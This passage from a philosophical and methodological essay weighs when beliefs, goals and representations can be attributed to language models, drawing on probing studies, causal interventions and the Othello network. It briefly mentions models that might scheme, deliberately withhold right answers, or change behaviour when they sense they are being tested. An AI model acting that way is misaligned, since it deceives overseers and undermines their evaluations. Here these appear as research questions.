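Coherence means that the state classifies related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence matters partly because decision theory and much of the philosophy of belief assume that believers are roughly coherent, and partly because we could not say what a model believed if the classification changed whenever somebody rephrased the sentence. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the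 number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that gives "even" and "odd" a 90% probability each is incoherent. Coherence alone proves little, however, because a state that represented "most Westerners believe this" instead of "this is true" would also pass most such checks.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It would fail if high values meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. Uniformity matters because researchers can check a probe only on questions whose answers they know, but they need it most for questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether a model that interviews job applicants is giving its real reasons for rejecting someone.

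The last condition, use, is that the model should rely on the state when it works out what to write. A belief that had no effect would not explain anything the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as less true, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. Use is hard to test in general because a belief's effect depends on the rest of the system. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently.

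All four conditions come in degrees. A state can be right about 70% of the sentences or 95%, work for most subjects but not all, and affect some answers more than others. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but we still say people have them. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a state meets the four conditions, the more it helps to think of it as a belief, and they set no minimum. This is sensible, but "the model believes it" can then describe either a strong result or a marginal one, so a researcher who uses the word "believes" should report how well the state met each condition.

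The conditions also shouldn't all count equally. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which better tools could make easier to satisfy, and they allow that a model might track truth in some piecemeal way. But what a model believes presumably doesn't depend on which tools researchers have. A lack of uniformity is therefore more a reason to distrust a probe on new subjects than to deny that the model has beliefs. The use condition matters much more, because a state the model doesn't use isn't a belief on any of these accounts.

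Whether models meet the representationalist standard is partly an open question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that models represent the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and it is hard to call something a belief if it guides the model under one wording but not another. They think this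 instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

### What a goal adds

Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it, along with your other beliefs, were true. A single action is therefore evidence only for a combination of belief and desire. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers, for example, fit either a desire to withhold the right answer or a desire to give it combined with a mistaken belief. Anyone who attributes one of these desires to the model has to assume something about its beliefs, and ought to have separate evidence for that assumption.

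A representationalist needs to find an internal state that represents an outcome and directs the model's actions towards it. Researchers can test for such a state by changing the model's information about how to reach the outcome. A coding agent that wants its program to run faster should drop a method when it learns that the method is slow, and try another that it expects to be faster. Finding such a state is harder than finding a belief. As Chalmers observes, training a probe requires knowing the right labels in advance. Researchers can label sentences as true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals.

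Behaviour is more promising evidence of goals than it used to be. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their approach when something fails. This looks very much like pursuing a goal. The two also urge caution, because the user's prompt supplies the goal, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and training, system instructions and user requests all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority.

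The first of these reasons seems weaker than the others, since employees also get many of their goals from somebody else and still have them. But it does limit what the behaviour can show. Working hard at an assigned task is evidence that an agent has a goal, but not that it has one it would pursue against its instructions, which is what people worried about scheming want to know.

Some accounts of desire require much more. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses one on which a system has a desire if it has enough of eight features, including taking pleasure in the thought that the desired thing is true, tending to believe that it is good, and paying attention to information about it. On the account that the philosopher Williams applies to language models, an intention also involves commitment to a plan. A model could easily meet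 Stalnaker's definition while meeting few of these conditions, so "the model wants to pass the test" can be true on one account and false on another, given the same evidence.

### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, beliefs and desires are part of a method for explaining what a system does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Smolin and Wilder wanted to know whether these predictions work, and they don't claim that the definition is the correct account of belief.

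Their test covers situations in which something is either true or false and the model must judge which under uncertainty. In the first domain, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolf is, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher result.

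There were 500 cases in each domain, and for every case the researchers put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, one of them as a number and the others as a choice among five categories. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. The remaining 12 specified when the model should say yes, in three different ways: by naming a probability threshold, by offering a bet, or by stating how much worse it was to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm. A bet that wins $r$ points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when $rp > 1 - p$, which is the same as

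$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the event. A bet that wins four points therefore calls for the same decision as an instruction to say yes above 20%. A model that had a stable estimate and followed instructions would treat the two prompts alike.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

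$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The value $\alpha_j$ captures how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ how strongly the answer depends on the belief. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The restriction matters, since a sufficiently flexible formula could use one number to encode any set of answers at all, and a good fit would then say nothing about belief.

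The researchers fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated $z$ from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the concordance (a version of AUROC that also covers answers other than yes or no) was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

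The predictions for the most capable models also remained highly accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two ways of specifying the decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two domains and tested it on the remaining one. This is the most impressive part of the study, because a formula that had only picked up the quirks of particular prompts would have failed these tests. It also partly answers Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability, at least for one-off decisions of this kind. The strongest model acted at close to the thresholds the prompts specified, while weaker models often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet.

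On the interpretationist definition, there is good evidence that the most capable of these models have beliefs about patients, players and experiments. What happens inside them is much less clear. The number $z$ is part of the researchers' formula, and nobody has found it in the network. A model might form one estimate of a patient's risk and use it for every answer. Or it might work out each answer separately from the same blood tests, in 16 sensible ways that happen to agree. The two models would behave alike, so an interpretationist would attribute the same beliefs to both, but only the first has the kind of internal state that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for. To tell them apart, researchers could find a candidate for the estimate in the activations, change it, and see whether all 16 answers changed together.

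Smolin and Wilder do not settle what the internal structure is, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their experiment also provides little evidence about what models want, because the prompts specified the payoffs.

### Predicting the next word

Deflationists think it is a mistake to attribute any mental state to a language model. Their best-known argument is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it doesn't know or believe anything.

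Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving more descendants, not for tracking the truth as such, but they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Training a model to predict text could have a similar effect. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, where a system that represents some physics can predict the next word more easily. Researchers therefore can't tell from the training objective alone what a model has inside, and have to examine the model itself.

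*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the deflationist's argument as an inference to the best explanation and finds two gaps in it. First, next-word prediction and mental states may not be competing explanations, just as finding Haiku's refusal mechanism did not rule out an aim of withholding answers. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-word prediction and logical reasoning. Second, even if the explanations do compete, "it predicts the next word" is a poor one, because it applies equally to a right answer, a wrong answer and nonsense, and so can't help predict which the model will produce. The hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs could more easily be wrong, but it implies that the model will succeed at new tasks of that kind.

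These replies remove an objection to attributing beliefs to models, but they aren't evidence that models have beliefs. In some cases the deflationist's explanation does compete with one that attributes mental states, and may well be the better one. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model may report conscious experience simply because its training text contains so many human reports of it. The same goes for some statements about goals. People have written many stories in which a machine doesn't want to be switched off, so a model saying this about itself is very weak evidence that it wants to keep running.

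Another deflationary argument is that models make mistakes that suggest they have memorised answers. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, the teacher should suspect memorisation. Some models fail in a similar way on an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that one failure can have many causes. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say two, although the ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that they can't reason. Some models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. These examples are a good reason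 not to draw conclusions from isolated errors, but a wide pattern of failures with no such explanation would still count against attributing beliefs or goals to a model.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think it can be legitimate to attribute states such as beliefs and desires to models, because on some plausible accounts these states are metaphysically undemanding, meaning that a system can have them without consciousness or a rich inner life. On one such account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is roughly an internal state that has content and plays the causal role that beliefs ordinarily play. Even if this account leaves out something important about human belief, a model that met its conditions would have a real, though simpler, mental state, which they call an F-belief. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

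Chalmers similarly avoids the dispute by using generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. But the less an attribution requires, the less we can infer from it. A researcher who defends "the model has a goal" in this sense can't then use that claim to show that the model is scheming. Such modest attributions work well as long as the headline uses the terms in the same modest sense.

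### Whether behaviour alone is evidence

Some critics of AI testing object to relying on behaviour at all, because people attribute minds far too easily. In the 1960s, some people even became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist. The critics conclude that a model's success on a test is no evidence of mental abilities unless there is a theoretical reason to think the model could have them, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) calls this reasoning the overattribution heuristic and argues that it leads to absurd results.

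Suppose, for illustration, that a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model understands language. Under the heuristic, the critic should keep this estimate whether the model passes or fails a conversation test. But the critic also thinks the result matters once we know whether the model has the theoretical feature.

| | Chance of understanding if the model passes | Chance of understanding if it fails |
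|---|---|---|
| The model has the feature | 90% | 60% |
| The model lacks the feature | 20% | 10% |

Passing makes understanding more likely in both rows. The overall chance can therefore stay at 30% only if passing also makes it less likely that the model has the feature. If $x$ is the chance that it has the feature, then after a pass

$$0.9x + 0.2(1 - x) = 0.3$$

which gives $x \approx 14\%$. After a failure, $0.6x + 0.1(1 - x) = 0.3$, which gives $x = 40\%$. The critic would have to regard failing the conversation test as a sign that a model's words are connected to the world. Rushing proves that this follows from the heuristic in general, and remarks that a trash can that doesn't answer questions would become a better candidate than an undergraduate who does.

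Behaviour alone can therefore be evidence of a mental state. If failing a test would lower the probability that a model has a mental state, passing it must raise that probability, so no one can consistently count a model's failures against it while giving its successes no weight. Critics could still say that behaviour is very weak evidence, but Rushing argues that they would then have to accept either the same absurdity or that sophisticated behaviour is very common. They may be able to accept the second option for language models, since fluent talk about beliefs and wishes is common among them whatever its cause. Success on a surprising new task is better evidence than fluent talk, because fewer rival explanations predict it.

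### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede worry, conversely, that researchers rely too much on what they find inside a model. They argue that a state could meet most or all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief, because it might only be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. An engineer might design a bridge as though every truck will be fully loaded, while knowing that most will not be. This assumption guides the work, fits with the engineer's other assumptions and applies to one bridge after another. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief.

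Beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same across contexts, whereas what a person accepts depends on what is at stake. The engineer, for example, might drop the assumption about trucks when guessing the weight of the next one for fun. Friedman and Duede therefore suggest varying the evidence and the practical stakes and observing what happens, though they haven't tried this on a model.

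A test might distinguish belief from acceptance by giving a model the same patient's results in two prompts. One prompt says the answer is for a practice quiz, and the other says a doctor will use it to choose a treatment. If the state that supposedly encodes the model's belief about the disease changes between the prompts, it looks more like acceptance than belief. A second comparison would keep the stakes the same and add a new test result, which should change a belief.

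The test has to separate the model's estimate from its threshold for acting on it, because a decision can change while the estimate stays the same. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of rain may leave the umbrella at home for a short walk but take it to an outdoor wedding. Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly separates the two, since the payoffs varied from prompt to prompt while the facts of each case stayed the same. The strongest model's answers fitted one estimate per case and roughly the thresholds that the payoffs called for, as a believer's should. But the payoffs were only points and relative costs mentioned in a prompt, which raise the stakes only mildly.

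Even a clear shift could be interpreted in more than one way. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different beliefs, and a model's beliefs might be fragmented too. Alternatively, the probe might be responding to the vocabulary of doctors and treatments. A prompt that mentioned an equally serious decision unrelated to the patient's disease would help rule out this second explanation.

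The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that their test can use internal evidence as well as behaviour. A researcher can record a probe's readings in the quiz and treatment versions as easily as the model's answers. The fault would then lie with the datasets researchers have used so far, and Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable one is itself a research task. Internal readings could be especially useful if a model changes its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because behavioural evidence is limited while access to models' internals is complete.

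Friedman and Duede deny only that such methods provide the largest part of the explanation. They seem to be right, because a probe tested in only one kind of context can't show whether a model believes a claim or merely goes along with it, however accurate the probe is.

### Who holds the belief

In the sentence "Claude believed it was being evaluated", the name "Claude" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the weights, the fixed numbers that training produced and that every conversation shares. It could refer to one running instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. Or it could refer to a persona, a character the model takes on in many conversations and can replace with another.

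Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. Someone who is asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, while a judgement someone is making right now is occurrent. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations occurrent ones. A belief that this conversation is a test must belong to an instance of the model, because the weights are the same in every conversation, whether or not it is a test.

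Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs can differ between instances with the same weights. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each patient's case several times, producing a different text each time, and then asked repeatedly for a probability after each text. About half the variation in the answers on a given case was explained by which reasoning text the model was continuing. Answers given after one text usually predicted further answers after that text better than they predicted answers after a different one, though they predicted those to some extent too. Instances of one model therefore have much in common but can still reach different conclusions about the same patient.

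Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to deal with instability. One is to treat instances as separate believers, so that a model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday could be two agents, of which only the second wants to win at chess. The other is to suppose that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains both behaviors. The first is easier to defend but makes each attribution much narrower. If every conversation creates a new agent, finding a hidden goal in one transcript is weak evidence that the goal is present in the next. Claiming that the model itself has the goal requires finding it in many unrelated conversations. If the goal appears only when the model plays a certain character, it is better to attribute it to that persona.

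Anyone who attributes a belief or goal should therefore say what holds it and which standard the attribution has to meet. The table lists the evidence each standard requires.

| Standard | What the model must have | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalist, for a belief | An internal state that marks claims as true and guides what the model does | Readings that are accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and interventions that change the model's answers to match |
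| Representationalist, for a goal | An internal state that represents an outcome and directs actions towards it | Interventions that redirect the model's actions, and changes of means when its information changes |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that a set of beliefs and goals predicts well | Successful predictions of new decisions, including in new wordings and new subjects |
| Modest inflationist | A simpler state, such as an F-belief, on a stated account | Whatever that account requires, with no stronger conclusions drawn from the word "belief" |
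| Belief as opposed to acceptance | A state that changes with the evidence and not with the stakes | Internal readings and behaviour from tests that vary the evidence and the stakes separately |

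## Showing that a model represents something and uses it

A state inside a model has to represent something to count as a belief or a goal. "The model represents P" is the weakest attribution researchers make, but it still combines four claims: researchers can decode P from the model's activations; the decoding works better than it would on a proper control, such as an untrained network; the model uses the information; and the state does the particular job researchers say it does. Each claim can be true when the next one is false.

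### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to match claims to evidence. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

Their example is refusal. An associational study records a layer's activations $h$ and finds that they help to predict whether the model refuses a request:

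$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) \neq P(\text{refusal})$$

This shows that a probe can decode refusal from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal.

An interventional study sets a layer's activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and compares $P(\text{refusal} \mid do(h = \tilde{h}))$ with the usual refusal rate. If the two differ, editing this layer changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. The layer may still not be the only mechanism of refusal, or even the usual one, and the edit may fail on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

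Counterfactual claims concern a single case, such as whether a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. Researchers can run the same prompt again with the change, but the answer can depend on whether they let later parts of the network react to it or hold those parts fixed. Joshi and colleagues therefore think that such claims need an explicit causal model of the system, and that without one the answer for one prompt is weak evidence about the next.

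Two common mistakes follow from ignoring the ladder. The first is to infer from successful patching that the patched components are necessary. Patching shows only that changing them is enough to shift the output, and changing other components might have done the same. The second is to infer from successful steering that the model represents the concept in question. Researchers can use a direction to make a model more polite even if that direction mixes several concepts.

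Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" a causal meaning, and some researchers probably mean less by them. But readers can't tell from the word "encodes" alone whether anyone intervened on the model.

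### Decoding from a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) use "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They give many examples from interpretability research. Probes recover information from networks with random weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in them. Even some causal methods, which match parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm, find matches in untrained networks.

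Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many random versions of the network and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tested}}$$

A small $p$ means the trained network's score would be surprising if training had made no difference. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01.

They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes can do well even on a random network because it gives each word its own list of numbers, and a probe can learn which lists tend to appear in positive sentences. When the probes identified parts of speech instead,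 only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks.

In a third experiment, which had a more encouraging result, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone (the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer) accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings and, by the end of the network, clearly better than the random layers. Training had therefore given the layers some geographical structure, though far less than comparing them with guessing would suggest.

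The controls in these experiments test different things. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained word lists and randomising only the layers, as in the geographical experiment, tests whether the layers add anything to the words. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network.

The information may still be present when a finding fails one of these controls. As Méloux and colleagues point out, BERT's other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the words. The model might well use that information. The control only rules out a mistaken claim about what the network computes.

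### Use, and the job a state does

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information an observer can decode from information a system uses. Neuroscientists can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

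Researchers usually test whether a model uses information by intervening on the state that carries it, as in the Dallas experiment. The change in behaviour has to match that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a state that carries information about parts of speech. If ablating it makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses but leaves its grammar intact, the model does not rely on that state to write grammatically.

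Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the behaviour, but components with different roles could produce the same effect. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once. If they permanently destroy the area instead, the singing also suffers but later recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted other circuits downstream, so it was a poor guide to what the area itself does. To establish a component's role, researchers need to say in advance which operation it performs, and what should change and what should stay the same when they disturb it.

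Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components often compensate for part of its lost contribution, to a degree that varies by input. A small effect can therefore mean either that the head did little or that later components compensated for much of what it did.

Disturbing several components together can help tell these apart. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has one half in each hemisphere. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could apparently preserve the plan and restore it in the other. An experiment on one half alone would have made that half look less important than it was.

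### A network that plays Othello

The best-studied network that seems to represent something is a small one that produces moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colour of the discs as well as which squares are occupied.

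*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network of the same kind as a language model on 20 million random games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

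Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, or about one square per board. On a random network, nonlinear probes were wrong on about 26%, so the nonlinear result easily passed this control. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

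A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the nonlinearity came from the choice of labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

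A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

$$m = c \times t$$

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and it follows that $c = m \times t$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ as separate directions, recovering the colour requires multiplying them, which a linear probe can't do. A nonlinear probe can. The earlier probes had thus done part of the work themselves, and the failure of the linear ones reflected the question rather than the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the finding and obtained it even in a network with a single layer.

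Both teams also edited the network's activations. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and, in each, changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

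This is much stronger evidence than showing that an edit has some effect. The hypothesis that the state stands for the board implies a specific set of legal moves after every edit, and the network's predictions nearly always matched that set. Li and colleagues also made 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game could reach, and the errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what to do on such boards, and the edited state can't be just a summary of the game so far.

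The same experiments show that a network can undo an edit to its internal state. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. For their main results, they repeated the edit at five layers in a row. Someone who had edited only one layer might have concluded that the network did not use the state.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and to use the board even when it might not need to.

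Later researchers found that the network computes the state of the board using many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who made that move. The rule is a good guess but can be wrong, because the move may have trapped discs along a different line.

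Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then ablated the neurons that respond when a particular line makes a given move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made it legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different line did. This difference shows that the neurons have a fairly specific role. The probability did not fall that far in the other 66% of positions, so other mechanisms usually keep it from collapsing.

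A network trained on different games can fail where this one succeeds. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and their probes decoded the board from its activations with an error of 9.4%, far lower than for a random network. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that this version treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Its activations carry a good deal of information about the board, but it does not behave as one would expect if it chose moves using a reliable representation of the board.

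Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. They found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, but they leave causal claims to future work. So far, there is good evidence that this network represents the board and uses that representation, but legality has only been shown to be decodable.

### Yetman's case for representation

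Yetman uses the Othello network to argue that representations drive at least some of the behaviour of language models. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour (behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances), and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

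The first condition is easy to meet. Yetman defines information as mutual information,

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, so that $I$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available where it was printed. Someone who uses the map to find their way relies only on the information about streets, so for that person it represents the streets and not the ink.

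The rival explanation is that a model works like a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and retrieves them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. If the Othello network were such a table, it should fail on games unlike those it had seen. Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

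Yetman's other example is a language model that was given 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and had to name colours from another. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when the experimenters rotated the whole colour space, which made every pair new but kept the relations between colours the same, and 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. Yetman infers that the model had learned the structure of the colour space, which is plausible, but the evidence is purely behavioural. Yetman warns elsewhere in the paper that behaviour alone never settles whether a system uses a representation. A driver who reaches a new destination, for example, may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn.

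Yetman's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on which rival explanations Yetman considered. One was that the model is a look-up table with some randomness added. Yetman rejects this because any such machine is equivalent to one without randomness. Another was that language models are blurry compressions of their training text. Yetman answers that compression may be how a model forms representations, so the two explanations don't compete. Yetman sees no other serious alternative.

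But a network might also generalise by using local rules that go straight from recent moves to legal moves, without representing the board. Withholding games from training does little to rule this out, because a rule about A4, B4 and C4 works just as well after an opening the network has never seen. The experiment is strong evidence against memorisation, but the network would succeed with either a representation of the board or a good set of local rules, so ruling out memorisation does not establish that it represents the board.

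The interventions are better evidence, and Yetman relies on them too. If the rules bypassed the board entirely, changing the state of one square should not produce almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board. The local rules that researchers have found can also be compatible with a board representation. Some update the squares and others read them, so they are part of how the network computes and uses that representation.

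The evidence therefore best fits a mixed explanation, in which the network represents the board, computes it with many imperfect rules, and sometimes finds moves by shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) recommends treating approximate results like these as evidence for a world model that only partly explains a system's behaviour. Yetman mentions the late-game shortcuts and accepts that models sometimes use look-up tables, but does not test whether the board still explains the network's success if the mixed explanation is right.

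The case is weaker still for large language models. Yetman cites an experiment in which researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise would not, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that features like this appear to meet all four conditions. By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, however, the experiment shows that researchers can use the feature to control the model, but not what the feature does at ordinary strength. The rules of Othello determine the correct response to every edit, but no such rules determine how a model should respond when it represents the Golden Gate Bridge more strongly. Researchers would therefore have to make more specific predictions before they intervene, such as which questions about San Francisco the model should answer differently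 and which it should answer as before.

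## Comparing explanations by simplicity, unification and other virtues

The mixed explanation of the Othello network is less neat than "the network consults an internal board". Many attributions of beliefs and goals appeal to people because they are neat, in that one belief or goal can explain behaviour that would otherwise need several explanations. That neatness supports an attribution only to the extent that neat explanations of trained networks tend to be true.

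### The virtues as formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the explanatory virtues that philosophers of science have proposed and give formulas for most of them, so that researchers can compare rival explanations of a network by the same measures. They distinguish virtues, which reliably indicate truth, from values, which are the properties researchers prize in practice, whether or not they indicate truth. They want the field to align its values with the virtues.

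In the table, $E$ is an explanation, $x$ is the set of observations that researchers used to build it, and $x_i$ is one of those observations. $B$ is the background theory and $k$ is a measure of complexity.

| Virtue | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $P(x \mid E)$ | How probable the observations are if $E$ is true |
| Precision | $\mathbb{E}[\log P(x \mid E)]$ | How narrowly $E$ concentrates its predictions, averaged over the data to expect if $E$ is true |
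| Co-explanation | $\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$ | How much more probable $E$ makes the observations jointly than it would if they were independent |
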